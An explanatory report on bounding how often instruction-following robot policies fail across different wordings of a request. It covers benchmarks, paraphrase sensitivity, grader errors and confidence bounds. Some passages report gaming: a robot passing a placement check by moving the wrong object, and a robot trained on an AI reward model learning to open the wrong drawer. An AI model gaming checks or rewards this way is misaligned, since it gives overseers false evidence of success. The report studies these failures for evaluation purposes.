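# Statistical bounds on how often robots fail at natural-language instructions

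## How robots take instructions, and how much wording matters

A language-conditioned policy is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction in everyday language and outputs actions. Users type or speak requests in their own words, so the same request can be worded in any number of ways, and a robot that succeeds with one wording may fail with another. Developers can test only some of these wordings. Inferring from those tests how the robot will perform on the rest is partly a language problem but mostly a statistical one.

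A task is the outcome the user requests, such as the carrot ending up on the plate. A phrasing is one exact wording of the request. A trial is one run of the robot on one phrasing in one scene, and it ends in success or failure.

Home robots that accept free-form requests are already on sale. In *Matic’s Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, Davis (2026) describes trying a vacuum cleaner whose owners can ask it to "vacuum the dining room rug and then mop the hard flooring in the bedroom". Google's Gemini model processes the sentence on a remote server. In research on robot arms, the sentence instead goes straight into the network that produces the motion.

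### From an image and a sentence to a motion

The most common network of this kind is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned how pictures and words relate from large collections of images and text. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, each with a short written label such as "clean up the kitchen".

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The network receives up to four camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the text. A component with about four billion parameters processes the images and words together. A smaller one, with 860 million parameters, uses the result to compute an "action chunk", a run of 50 movement commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these at 50 commands per second, so the network computes a new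 chunk from fresh images every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

The process is a loop. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that each movement changes the scene and therefore the next image. They add that completing a task depends on the physical effect, not on producing a plausible series of actions. The network uses the instruction to compute every chunk and doesn't look it up in a table of known commands, so changing a word can alter the motion at any point, by a little or a lot.

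The instructions used to train a VLA vary little in wording. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in several widely used collections of robot recordings were unique.

### How benchmarks score a policy

Most published success rates for VLAs come from simulation, especially from a benchmark called LIBERO. Its best-known suites each contain ten tabletop tasks. Each task has one fixed instruction and 50 starting arrangements of the objects, which makes 500 trials per suite. A program checks the simulated scene and counts a trial as a success if the objects reach the required state before time runs out. The score is the percentage of successes.

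That score covers one phrasing per task, usually one the model saw in training. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers fine-tune a model for LIBERO by training it further on the benchmark's own demonstrations with ten instruction strings, then score it on the same ten, "character for character". The scenes also hardly change between training and testing. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced an instruction about salad dressing with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same motion and still reached for the salad dressing.

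Such a result complicates any test of wording. If the network can identify the task from the picture alone, rewording the instruction will do no harm, and the robot will look robust only because it doesn't need the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions for ten models, and success rates fell by 14 to 50 percentage points. Yet one of these models did about as well on a whole suite of tasks with blank instructions as with the real ones.

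Instructions matter more when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten tasks that share a single scene, replacing the instruction in each trial with one for a different task. Every model they tested completed the newly requested task in 76% to 99% of trials and never completed the original one. *MESA* (2026), a newer benchmark, varies its objects and their placement widely so that robots need the instruction to succeed. When its developers substituted random instructions, success dropped sharply.

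Even a model that follows instructions can be sensitive to small changes in wording, though models differ a great deal. Ide and colleagues added two neutral words, which named no object, direction or action, to the end of standard instructions. One small model lost 76 points and a related model lost 32. When they drew the two words at random from a list of ordinary words, six other models changed by at most 4.5 points on average. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two leading VLAs were comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing but highly sensitive to direction words.

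### What a single edit can do

Averages of this kind can hide individual phrasings that fail almost every time. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for such phrasings in simulation, using two of Physical Intelligence's earlier models. One was a version of π0 that other researchers had fine-tuned on several rewordings of each instruction to make it less sensitive to wording. The other was π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO.

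The researchers studied single-edit swings, which are pairs of phrasings of the same task that differ by one edit and whose success rates differ by more than chance readily explains. To find swings, they generated many rewordings of each task and scored them. A large language model then used the scores to propose small sets of phrasings that differ by one edit. For π0, they ran 72 simulated trials of each phrasing in a set, three on each of 24 fixed arrangements of the objects. For π0.5, they ran 50, one on each of 50 arrangements. They used the same arrangements and random seeds for every phrasing in a set, which reduces the effect of luck on the comparison.

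To judge a gap, Watts and Cui used the two-proportion z test. If two phrasings succeed at rates p₁ and p₂ in n trials each, and p is the average of the two rates, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If the two phrasings work equally well, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. A gap with z outside that range is called "statistically significant at the 5% level". For π0.5, the gap also had to be at least 18 points.

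π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with the instruction "switch on the stove" but in only 2% (one trial in 50) with "switch on the hot plate", a difference with a z-score of about 9.8. Plainer wording did not always work better. In another set, "fire up the stove" always worked, while "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. π0 succeeded in 69% of trials with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and in 8% when "purple" was left out. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for π0 and 56 for π0.5. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

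Some of these effects hold across tasks and others reverse. Calling the eggplant "purple" in the instruction gained 61 points on one task and lost 30 on another. A developer could not have predicted that by reading the sentences, so a small hand-picked set of test phrasings is a poor guide to how the robot will handle other phrasings.

Some of the swings Watts and Cui list may be due to chance because, as they acknowledge, they did not correct for the number of comparisons. They tested 426 pairs of phrasings on π0.5, and at the 5% level about 21 of these would look significant even if wording never mattered. They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 by hand, because the losing phrasing used a noun such as "bottle" that could fit more than one object in the scene. In those cases the robot may have failed because it lacked information rather than because of a quirk of wording.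 They kept the sets in which the ambiguous phrasing won.

These doubts matter little for the largest swings. A z of 9.8 is far larger than 426 attempts would produce by chance, but a gap near 18 points could be due to chance. On tasks included in π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is close to what chance alone could produce. The evidence about π0.5 therefore comes almost entirely from tasks it was trained on, where Watts and Cui suspect that it relies on memorised phrasings.

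They also searched for the best phrasing of each task. In each of three rounds, a model wrote 16 rewordings, guided by earlier scores. For π0, they chose the phrasing that did best over 36 trials on 18 of the 24 arrangements. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, so they retested that phrasing with 12 trials on every arrangement. The gain was the same on the six arrangements that had not been used to choose it.

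This comparison covered 12 tasks. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points better on the five tasks whose nouns occur in its training language than on the seven with unfamiliar nouns. With the best phrasings, the difference shrank to 3 points, so wording explained much of the apparent inability to handle new tasks. For π0.5, convoluted phrasings cut success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning. On the other tasks, it succeeded about half the time with standard, ordinary and convoluted phrasings, but the best phrasings from the search raised that to 66%.

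These results come from two models in simulation, and their cause remains unexplained. Ai and colleagues report that the newer π0.7 does much better than π0.5 on unusual requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", while the older models match it on simple ones. The exact figures will soon be out of date. Watts and Cui went on to derive rules from their scores for rewriting a user's sentence before the robot acts.

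### Why nobody can list the phrasings

In a hypothetical example, a kitchen robot performs 20 tasks, including putting a carrot on a plate and switching on the stove. Its developers can run at most 300 trials on the physical robot and 3,000 in simulation. They want to know how often it will fail when people ask for things in their own words.

The obvious plan is to write down every way of asking and test them all. A small count shows where that leads. For the carrot, allow six openings (nothing, "please", "can you", "could you", "I'd like you to", "go ahead and"), five verbs (put, place, set, move, drop), four names for the carrot, three prepositions (on, onto, on top of), four names for the plate and five endings (nothing, "for me", "now", "thanks", "when you get a chance"). That is 27 fragments, and they combine into

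6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 7,200 phrasings.

Twenty tasks with 7,200 phrasings each have 144,000 phrasings in total. Testing each phrasing once would take 48 times the simulation budget of 3,000 trials, and a single trial gives little information about how often a robot fails on that phrasing. At 50 trials per phrasing, the simulated trials cover 60 phrasings, or three per task, and the 300 physical trials cover six in total.

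The figure of 7,200 covers only one sentence pattern. A speaker can always add a detail ("the carrot next to the blue bowl"), so the list could go on indefinitely. People also use other patterns. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and collected 750 instructions. Some people named an action, others described the result they wanted, and others stated only a purpose, as in "I want to clear the table". Xu and Wu argue that no fixed list of paraphrases captures this variety.

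Watts and Cui found in a survey that people rarely word a request the same way. They showed acquaintances videos of 12 tasks and asked how they would request each one from a child, an adult and a robot. Of the 392 phrasings they collected, 363 were different.

### Three claims that sound alike

Without a complete list, the kitchen robot's developers have to decide what to claim. They might claim that the robot rarely fails in use, that few phrasings make it fail, or that no phrasing does.

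The failure rate is the probability that a trial fails when task, phrasing and scene come from a stated distribution, such as the requests that users make. It weights each phrasing by how often it occurs, whereas a count of failing phrasings weights them all equally. For example, if people use 1,000 phrasings for the stove and the robot fails only on one that accounts for 30% of requests, the failure rate is 30%. If it instead fails on 600 strange phrasings that together make up 1% of requests, the failure rate is 1%, even though most phrasings fail.

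No number of successful trials can prove that no phrasing fails, though a single failure disproves it. Testing can't even prove that one particular phrasing never fails, since a phrasing that fails in 2% of trials has a 36% chance of getting through 50 trials without a failure (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Each phrasing has its own failure rate, anywhere from 0 to 100%, so anyone who counts "failing phrasings" must first say how high a rate counts as failing.

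The published swings refute the strongest claim for the two models concerned. They don't show how often the robots fail in use, because the search deliberately picked extreme pairs. In a separate test, Watts and Cui gave the π0.5 model 100 ordinary phrasings, written by another model, of ten tasks from its fine-tuning, and it succeeded in 93.6% of trials. A robot can therefore fail about 6% of the time across ordinary phrasings and still fail 98% of the time on a particular one.

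### Sampling, independence and confidence

Of the three quantities, developers can estimate only the failure rate without a list or count of the possible phrasings. If they could sample at random from all the requests that users will make next year, each request would have the same chance of selection, so a phrasing would tend to appear in proportion to its use. With a true failure rate of 10%, a sample of 300 requests will contain about 30 failures, and roughly seven in ten such samples will contain between 25 and 35. Phrasings that an engineer thinks up, or that a language model selects because they look troublesome, are not a random sample of users' requests, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the rate across all requests.

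The calculation also requires independent draws, meaning that once we know the overall failure rate, the result of one draw doesn't help us predict the next. Repeats of one phrasing break this condition. Fifty trials of "switch on the hot plate" may produce 49 failures, but we learn about only one phrasing. Watts and Cui account for this when they compare methods on their 363 human phrasings. They ran each phrasing on 24 arrangements, for a total of 8,712 trials, but give the sample size as 363. Even 363 may overstate the number of independent phrasings, because they came from only 37 survey submissions and one person's requests tend to resemble each other.

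A robot can pass a short test by luck, and the confidence level accounts for that chance. A robot that fails on 20% of requests will still pass ten independent trials without a failure 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so ten clean trials are weak evidence that a robot's failure rate is below 20%. The same robot will pass 14 trials without a failure only 4% of the time. Developers who follow the rule "after 14 clean trials, state that the failure rate is below 20%" will therefore be wrong about such a robot in fewer than one study in 20, and about a worse robot even less often. More generally, an upper bound at 95% confidence is computed by a procedure whose result falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated studies.

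The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time over repeated use. It does not mean that the robot handles 95% of phrasings, or that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right. The guarantee also covers only the set of requests from which the trials were drawn. If the kitchen robot passes 14 trials on requests drawn at random from those its own engineers type, the 20% bound on its failure rate applies to the engineers' requests and may not hold for other people's.

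## Defining the failure, the valid phrasings and the users

Before sampling requests, the kitchen robot's developers must decide what counts as a failure, which sentences count as requests for a task, and which users' requests to sample. If they decide after seeing the results, they can excuse a failure by ruling that the sentence "wasn't really a request for the carrot", and the confidence level doesn't account for such exclusions. Each choice can change the measured failure rate by tens of percentage points, often more than chance does in a few hundred trials.

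### When a trial counts as a failure

An object can reach the right place and then move out of it, so a robot's failure rate depends on when the trial is scored. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three world-action models, which are robot controllers that predict future camera images along with their movements. In each of 864 simulated trials, the instruction was to place one object beside, in front of, behind or on top of another. A placement was stable if the arrangement held for one second with the object supported, almost still and clear of the gripper. On average, the models reached a stable placement at some point in 43.2% of trials, but only 21.8% of trials ended with one. The failure rate is therefore 57% if a stable placement at any point counts as success, or 78% if the trial must end with one. LIBERO ends a trial as soon as the objects reach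 the required state, so it uses the more generous rule.

A robot can also pass a check on the final arrangement without doing what it was asked. In one of these trials, the robot was supposed to put a cube behind a bowl but passed the check by moving the bowl instead. Three of the twelve goals were already met at the start, so a robot could pass them by doing nothing.

A rule written to catch wrong-object failures can still miss some. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from an AI model called Robometer as the reward. They defined a wrong-object failure as opening the upper drawer while failing to open the middle one. After training, the rate of these failures had risen by 10.9 percentage points. The share of trials in which the upper drawer opened at all rose more, by 15.7 points, because in some trials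 the robot opened both drawers, which counted as a success.

Evaluations should count harm separately from task failure. A robot that delivers the carrot but knocks a glass off the counter has still completed its task. Researchers now build benchmarks for this "success-safety gap", and *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) cites one of them. Developers will probably accept far fewer broken glasses than missed carrots, so a single failure rate for both would hide the more important number.

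A robot should sometimes ask a question before acting. With two blocks on the table, "pick up the block" doesn't specify which one. The benchmark in *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) counts any action on such an instruction as a failure and accepts only a request for clarification. That rule is incomplete for a home robot, because a robot could satisfy it by questioning every request. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found that software agents for data science often asked questions about fully specified tasks when allowed to ask, while agents told to hold back from asking often chose an interpretation silently when the task was ambiguous. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate their grasp of vague commands, so robots built on them are likely to act when they should ask.

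A gripper can also slip on a carrot however the user words the request. The failure rate should include such slips because the user doesn't get the carrot, whatever the cause. To learn how much the wording contributes, developers can run a standard phrasing in the same scenes and compare the results. Sorting failures by cause is less reliable because it depends on convention. For example, *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) classes taking the wrong object as misunderstanding the task if the instruction identified the object by its position, as in "the middle bowl", but as misperceiving the scene if the instruction named it directly. Studies that sort failures by cause tend to attribute them to language. *LIBERO-Para* (2026) attributes 80% to 96% of failures on reworded instructions to the robot setting off on the wrong course, and *APT* (2026) classed all 20 failures of π0.5 on a multi-step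 test as language-related.

The developers of the invented kitchen robot might count a trial as a success if the requested object is in the requested place five seconds after the robot stops, and the robot has moved nothing else out of place. If the request fits two objects, the robot would succeed only by asking which one the user means. Asking when only one object fits would count as a failure. The developers would count any harm separately.

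### Which phrasings are valid

A valid phrasing is one that a competent listener in the scene would take as a request for the task. The definition includes the scene because "the bowl" is clear only when the table has one bowl. Position words also depend on the scene. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* notes that "the back bowl" in one LIBERO scene means the bowl nearest the robot. A person standing across the table could reasonably mean a different bowl.

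Li and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of validity in robot instructions. They first used a language model to reword the instructions for 40 LIBERO tasks. For each task, they asked for ten rewordings of each of five kinds, such as replacing words with synonyms or restructuring the sentence. The model had to keep every object, colour, position and goal, and leave any vagueness in place.

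The 2,000 candidates then went through two filters. A second language model, acting as judge, accepted a rewording only if it would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing as the original in every situation. The other filter required a score of at least 0.55 for similarity in meaning. The judge rejected 115 candidates, and the similarity filter removed only three more. One candidate that used "drop" for placing an object scored 0.93, but the judge rejected it because dropping isn't careful placement. The earlier count of 7,200 ways to ask for the carrot included "drop" among its five verbs, so this judge would probably have rejected a fifth of those phrasings. From the accepted rewordings, Li and colleagues kept seven per brief, chosen to differ as much as possible from each other.

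They tested three of these per task on OpenVLA, a VLA released in 2024. On the LIBERO suite whose tasks differ in where a bowl stands, the model succeeded in 85.6% of 250 trials with the original instructions and in 47.6% with a rewording, a loss of 38 points. The 95% interval for the loss was 31 to 45 points, or 22 to 53 when they allowed for having only ten tasks. The change varied widely by task. Success fell from 100% to 32% on one task and rose from 84% to 92% on another.

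Flaws in the test could explain some of that loss. One rewording describes a place on the table and continues "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate", which a listener could hear as a remark rather than an instruction. To check the AI judge, one of the researchers read all 240 rewordings that the robots had received in the main tests, in shuffled order and without seeing which brief had produced each. The researcher judged whether a robot that carried out the original instruction exactly would also have carried out the rewording exactly. For 78 of them, or 32%, it would not have.

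Li and colleagues then recalculated every loss using only the trials whose rewording had passed the human check. For OpenVLA on the bowl tasks, 143 of the 250 trials remained and the loss was 35.7 points. Across models and suites, all the recalculated losses fell inside their original 95% intervals. So the invalid phrasings had not created the effect, although with fewer trials the check couldn't rule out a modest contribution. On LIBERO-Goal, a suite whose ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA lost 56 points on the rewordings judged to change the task and 32 on the rest. Some of that difference may come from the robot correctly doing the changed task.

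The 32% figure comes from one person who knew the study's hypotheses and recorded no reasons, so it may reflect a strict reader as much as a lax AI judge. The criterion also requires exact equivalence, which is narrower than validity as defined here and excludes many of the indirect requests people make. For example, "I want to clear the table" doesn't always mean the same as "put the carrot on the plate", but if only a carrot is left on the table, a competent listener might well put it on the plate.

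A comparison between two large success rates can still hold when many of the test phrasings are invalid, but a claim that the robot rarely fails can't. If 2% of the kitchen robot's test phrasings ask for something other than the intended task, and the robot does what they ask, the developers will record a failure rate of at least 2% even if the robot makes no mistakes. A sound procedure is to show each phrasing, with a picture of its scene, to several people who don't know how the robot did, and to decide in advance how many must agree that the phrasing is valid.

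### Checking that the robot uses the instruction

Some robots look robust to changes in wording only because they ignore their instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on LIBERO with images alone. This model succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials on three suites, close to the 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of a model that also received the text. On LIBERO-Goal, the image-only model succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random.

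Li and colleagues devised a wrong-instruction probe to detect this. They left the scene and the scoring rule alone but gave the robot the instruction for a different task from the same suite. Any success on the original task must then have come from the scene. They define the language share as

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction.

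A share near 0% means that the robot can succeed without the instruction, and 100% means that it never succeeds without the right one. A wrong instruction is a better test than a blank one, because a blank instruction is unlike anything in training and may cause failures for that reason alone. The share is still an upper limit on how often the robot needs the instruction, since a wrong instruction can make it fail where it would have succeeded with none.

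The results for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger successor to OpenVLA, vary greatly by suite:

| LIBERO suite | Right instruction | Wrong instruction | Language share | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | 3.0 points |
| Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | 1.0 point |
| Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.4 points |

Only the loss on Goal is too large for chance to readily explain. On Long, the wrong instructions named things that weren't in the scene, so that row shows what the robot does when it can't follow the instruction. The original OpenVLA needed the instruction for at least 97% of its success on every suite, and rewording lowered its success rate by 16 to 38 points. Relying heavily on the instruction makes such a loss possible but not certain. For example, π0.5 needed the instruction for 67% of its success on Object,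 but rewording didn't lower its success rate there.

The probe also helps to judge a repair. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on its own demonstrations, replacing the original instructions with 210 rewordings. This eliminated the 38-point loss, and the model did as well on conversational phrasings it had never seen. A control model given the same extra training with the original instructions still lost 32 points. The retrained model was still using the words rather than ignoring them, since it succeeded in only 2.8% of trials with wrong instructions, compared with 2.4% before retraining.

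Every test scene for the kitchen robot should allow several of the 20 tasks, so that only the instruction identifies the right one.

### Where the phrasings come from

Developers' vocabulary is a poor guide to the words other people will use. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to name objects and actions in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A program that accepts only its designer's favourite word will therefore fail most newcomers; in simulations, the failure rate was 80% to 90% in many common situations. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports the measured range as 0.07 to 0.18 and notes that people might describe removing a file as deleting, erasing, killing or trashing it.

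These studies concern single words, and a robot that tolerates synonyms needn't fail on an unexpected one. But a request contains several word choices. If two people had a 0.18 probability of agreeing on each of the verb, the object and the destination, and these were independent, they would agree on all three 0.6% of the time (0.18³ ≈ 0.006). Everyday kitchen words are surely more uniform than that, though the survey by Watts and Cui also suggests that people's wording varies.

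**Logs** of real requests are the only source that records both how often people ask for each task and how they word it. They don't exist before release, and someone has to infer what each user wanted before scoring anything. They also come from people who have adapted to the machine. Brennan describes experiments with simulated database systems that sometimes answered a question using a different word from the user's. At their next opportunity, users switched to the system's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. If the system first asked whether they meant that word, the figures were 94% and 88%. A kitchen robot that announces "carrot on the dish" will lead its owners to say "dish", the word that lowered π0.5's score by 56 points. Owners also presumably stop using phrasings that fail, so a log from the sixth month will tend to show a lower failure rate than one from the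 first day.

**Elicitation** means asking people to word requests for a test. Xu and Wu, like Watts and Cui, showed participants videos, which keeps a written instruction from influencing their wording. The method can be used before release and captures first attempts. But participants are often colleagues or acquaintances, and someone describing a video already knows what the robot will do. Elicitation also doesn't show how often each task comes up at home, so the developers have to choose those weights separately. Asking many people for one request each is better than asking a few people for many. Brennan found that speakers in different conversations chose the same term for an object only 10% of the time, whereas people who had settled on a term with a partner tended to keep it.

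**AI generators** are fast and very cheap. Li and colleagues spent $7.25 on writing and judging their whole collection. The drawback is that the failure rate depends heavily on the brief. OpenVLA's results on the bowl tasks, with the same 250 starting arrangements each time, were as follows:

| Brief to the generator | Success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instruction) | 85.6% | 14.4% |
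| Replace words with synonyms | 70.8% | 29.2% |
| Rephrase conversationally | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Add typing and transcription errors | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Rephrase as different people would | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Restructure the sentence | 37.6% | 62.4% |

None of these is the failure rate for users, because nobody knows how often users phrase instructions in the way each row describes. Selecting the rewordings that differed most from each other made the sample even less like ordinary speech. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models from a single company wrote and judged every phrasing, all in English, and that phrasings written by people would be a stronger test.

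**A program** can define the distribution exactly. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The user describes possible situations as a graph, in which points stand for things or questions and links connect related ones. The program picks part of the graph at random, using weights the user sets, and inserts it into sentence templates. Every run gives an independent draw from the same distribution, as the standard statistical bounds require. Chaudhary and colleagues tested language models, and vision-language models that advise a driver, but not robots. They found that one driving model gave unsafe or incorrect answers at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain.

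The carrot phrasings show how this would work. Suppose the program opens with "please" 20% of the time, uses "put" 60% of the time, "carrot" 90%, "on" 80% and "plate" 90%, and adds no ending 70% of the time. If it makes these choices independently, the probability of "please put the carrot on the plate" is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4%, compared with 0.014% if all 7,200 phrasings were equally likely. Anyone can inspect these weights and dispute them, which isn't possible with a language model's habits. But they are still the programmer's guesses, and the program never produces a sentence pattern that its author didn't think of.

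Before release, elicited phrasings are probably the best basis for a claim about users. Generators and programs are better suited to producing the thousands of variations needed to search for weaknesses.

### Errors in automatic grading

Each trial needs a grader to decide whether the robot succeeded. In simulation, the grader can be a program that reads the objects' positions, and its mistakes come mostly from flaws in its rule, as when the bowl moved instead of the cube. For a physical robot, the grader is a person or, increasingly, a vision-language model given the video and the instruction.

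Such a model can itself be sensitive to the wording under test. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified rewordings of their instructions. They gave AI graders the same recording with different wordings and found that the wording alone could change the verdict from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably help, but models trained specifically to score robot recordings were much more stable. *GridWM-Judge* reports a similar problem in simple grid worlds, where harmless changes to the wording, the order of the evidence or the drawing style could change a verdict.

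This kind of error can make the wording seem to affect the robot's failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of trials whether the user says "plate" or "dish". The grader catches every failure, but it also wrongly marks 1% of the successes with "plate" and 10% of the successes with "dish" as failures. The recorded failure rates will be about 6% for "plate" and 14.5% for "dish". The developers can prevent this by giving the grader the same description of the task, whatever the user said.

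A fixed description doesn't make the grader accurate, however. Let f be the true failure rate, a the share of successes that the grader wrongly fails, and m the share of failures that it misses. The recorded failure rate is then

q = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a.

For a perfect robot, f is zero and q equals a. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of successes, a perfect robot's recorded failure rate approaches 2% as trials increase. If the grader also misses 10% of failures, a robot that truly fails 1% of the time has a recorded rate of 2.9%. Over 300 trials, that is about nine recorded failures, compared with six for the perfect robot, a difference that chance could easily produce.

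Real graders can be much worse. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer's test for success accepted 73% of the true successes and 89% of the trials in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. A robot that always opened the right drawer would therefore have a recorded failure rate of 27%. One that opened the wrong drawer half the time would have a recorded rate of 19% (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.11) and appear better. These figures come from a single task. The usual check on a grader's accuracy wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because other kinds of failure, which are easy to recognise, were about five times as common.

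If the developers know a and m, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

f = (q − a)/(1 − a − m).

They have to estimate both a and m from trials that people have also graded, and small errors matter. With a recorded failure rate of 2.9% and m at 10%, the true rate is 2.1% if a is 1%, and zero if a is 2.9%. The share of missed failures, m, is even harder to estimate because a good robot produces few failures to check. A grader that misses 26% of failures will still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

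Having people review part of the results is safer. Suppose an automatic grader fails 60 of the kitchen robot's 3,000 simulated trials. Reviewers watch all 60 and confirm 45. They also watch a random 300 of the 2,940 trials that passed and find no missed failures. The passes could include as many as 27 failures, and a review of this size would still miss all of them more than 5% of the time. The 3,000 trials may therefore contain 72 failures, or 2.4%, although the reviewers confirmed only 1.5%. Even if the grader had failed no trials, the same review of 300 passes would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 0.9%. Unless the developers have other evidence that the grader misses very few failures, 3,000 automatically graded trials can't show a much lower failure rate than the 300 that people watched.

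## Bounding the failure rate from a random sample of phrasings

Suppose the kitchen robot's developers draw 300 requests, each with its own phrasing and scene, at random from a stated distribution and run one physical trial of each. Assume for now that people grade every trial correctly. If the draws are independent, the developers need only the number of failures to compute an upper bound on the failure rate. Running 30 phrasings ten times each would require a different calculation.

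### When no trial fails

A robot with failure rate p gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound u at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper bound u is wrong only if the true failure rate is above it, and a robot with a rate that high would complete every trial without a failure less than 5% of the time. For 300 trials with no failures, u is 0.99%.

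There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − u is about −u when u is small, so u is roughly 3/n. A bound ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials:

| Upper bound at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

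The developers' 3,000 simulated trials would bound the failure rate at 0.1% if none failed. That bound would apply only to the simulated robot, and only if the automatic grader missed almost no failures.

A good robot can easily miss these targets. One that fails on 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, completes 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 74%. Developers can therefore expect to show a rate below 1% with 300 trials only if the true rate is far lower.

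Robotics papers usually report far fewer trials. *HAF-VLA* (2026), which introduces a controller for humanoid robots, gives results from ten physical trials per task, with 95% intervals. For one of the methods it compares, the interval for the success rate was 0% to 28% when no trials succeeded and 11% to 60% when three did. These intervals are two-sided, with about a 2.5% chance of error at each end. By that stricter standard, 300 trials without a failure would give an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate.

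### When some trials fail

If the robot fails k times, the same reasoning gives a bound u, the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%. The probability of exactly i failures in n trials is C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. The developers add these probabilities for i from 0 to k and find the u that makes the total 0.05. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. With no failures, it reduces to the formula above.

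For 300 trials, the bounds are:

| Failures | Observed failure rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

With three failures in 300 trials, the best single estimate of the failure rate is 1%. But a robot with a failure rate of 2.6% averages about eight failures in 300 trials and has three or fewer about 5% of the time, so the developers can't rule that rate out.

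Researchers use the same calculation for language models. Chaudhary and colleagues can apply it to the prompts their program samples. They argue that statistical claims of this kind are the strongest attainable in practice, because methods that inspect a network's internal workings don't scale to current models and some local failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. The calculation can also give a lower bound on the failure rate. *BEAVER* (2025) used 300 sampled prompts per task to establish, at 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

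### The method applied to robots

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) sets out this method for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The method gives a lower bound on the success rate, and therefore an upper bound on the failure rate. The calculation requires no knowledge of the robot's network or the physics of the scene.

The bound requires trials that are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing a test plan before the first trial, with the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions. They give two examples of how testers break the assumptions: continuing until enough trials have succeeded, and letting conditions drift, as when the sun sets during the tests. With the kitchen robot, the requests could also drift if volunteers see how it responds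 and start to word them differently.

Their bound is slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson, which is looser than necessary because failures come in whole numbers. If a robot's true failure rate is 2%, the Clopper-Pearson bound after 300 trials falls below 2% only when the robot failed at most once. This happens in 1.7% of studies, although the procedure allows errors in 5%.

Vincent and colleagues use up that spare allowance by adding a random number U, between 0 and 1, to the count of successes. After n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

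1 − (0.05/(1 − U))^(1/n).

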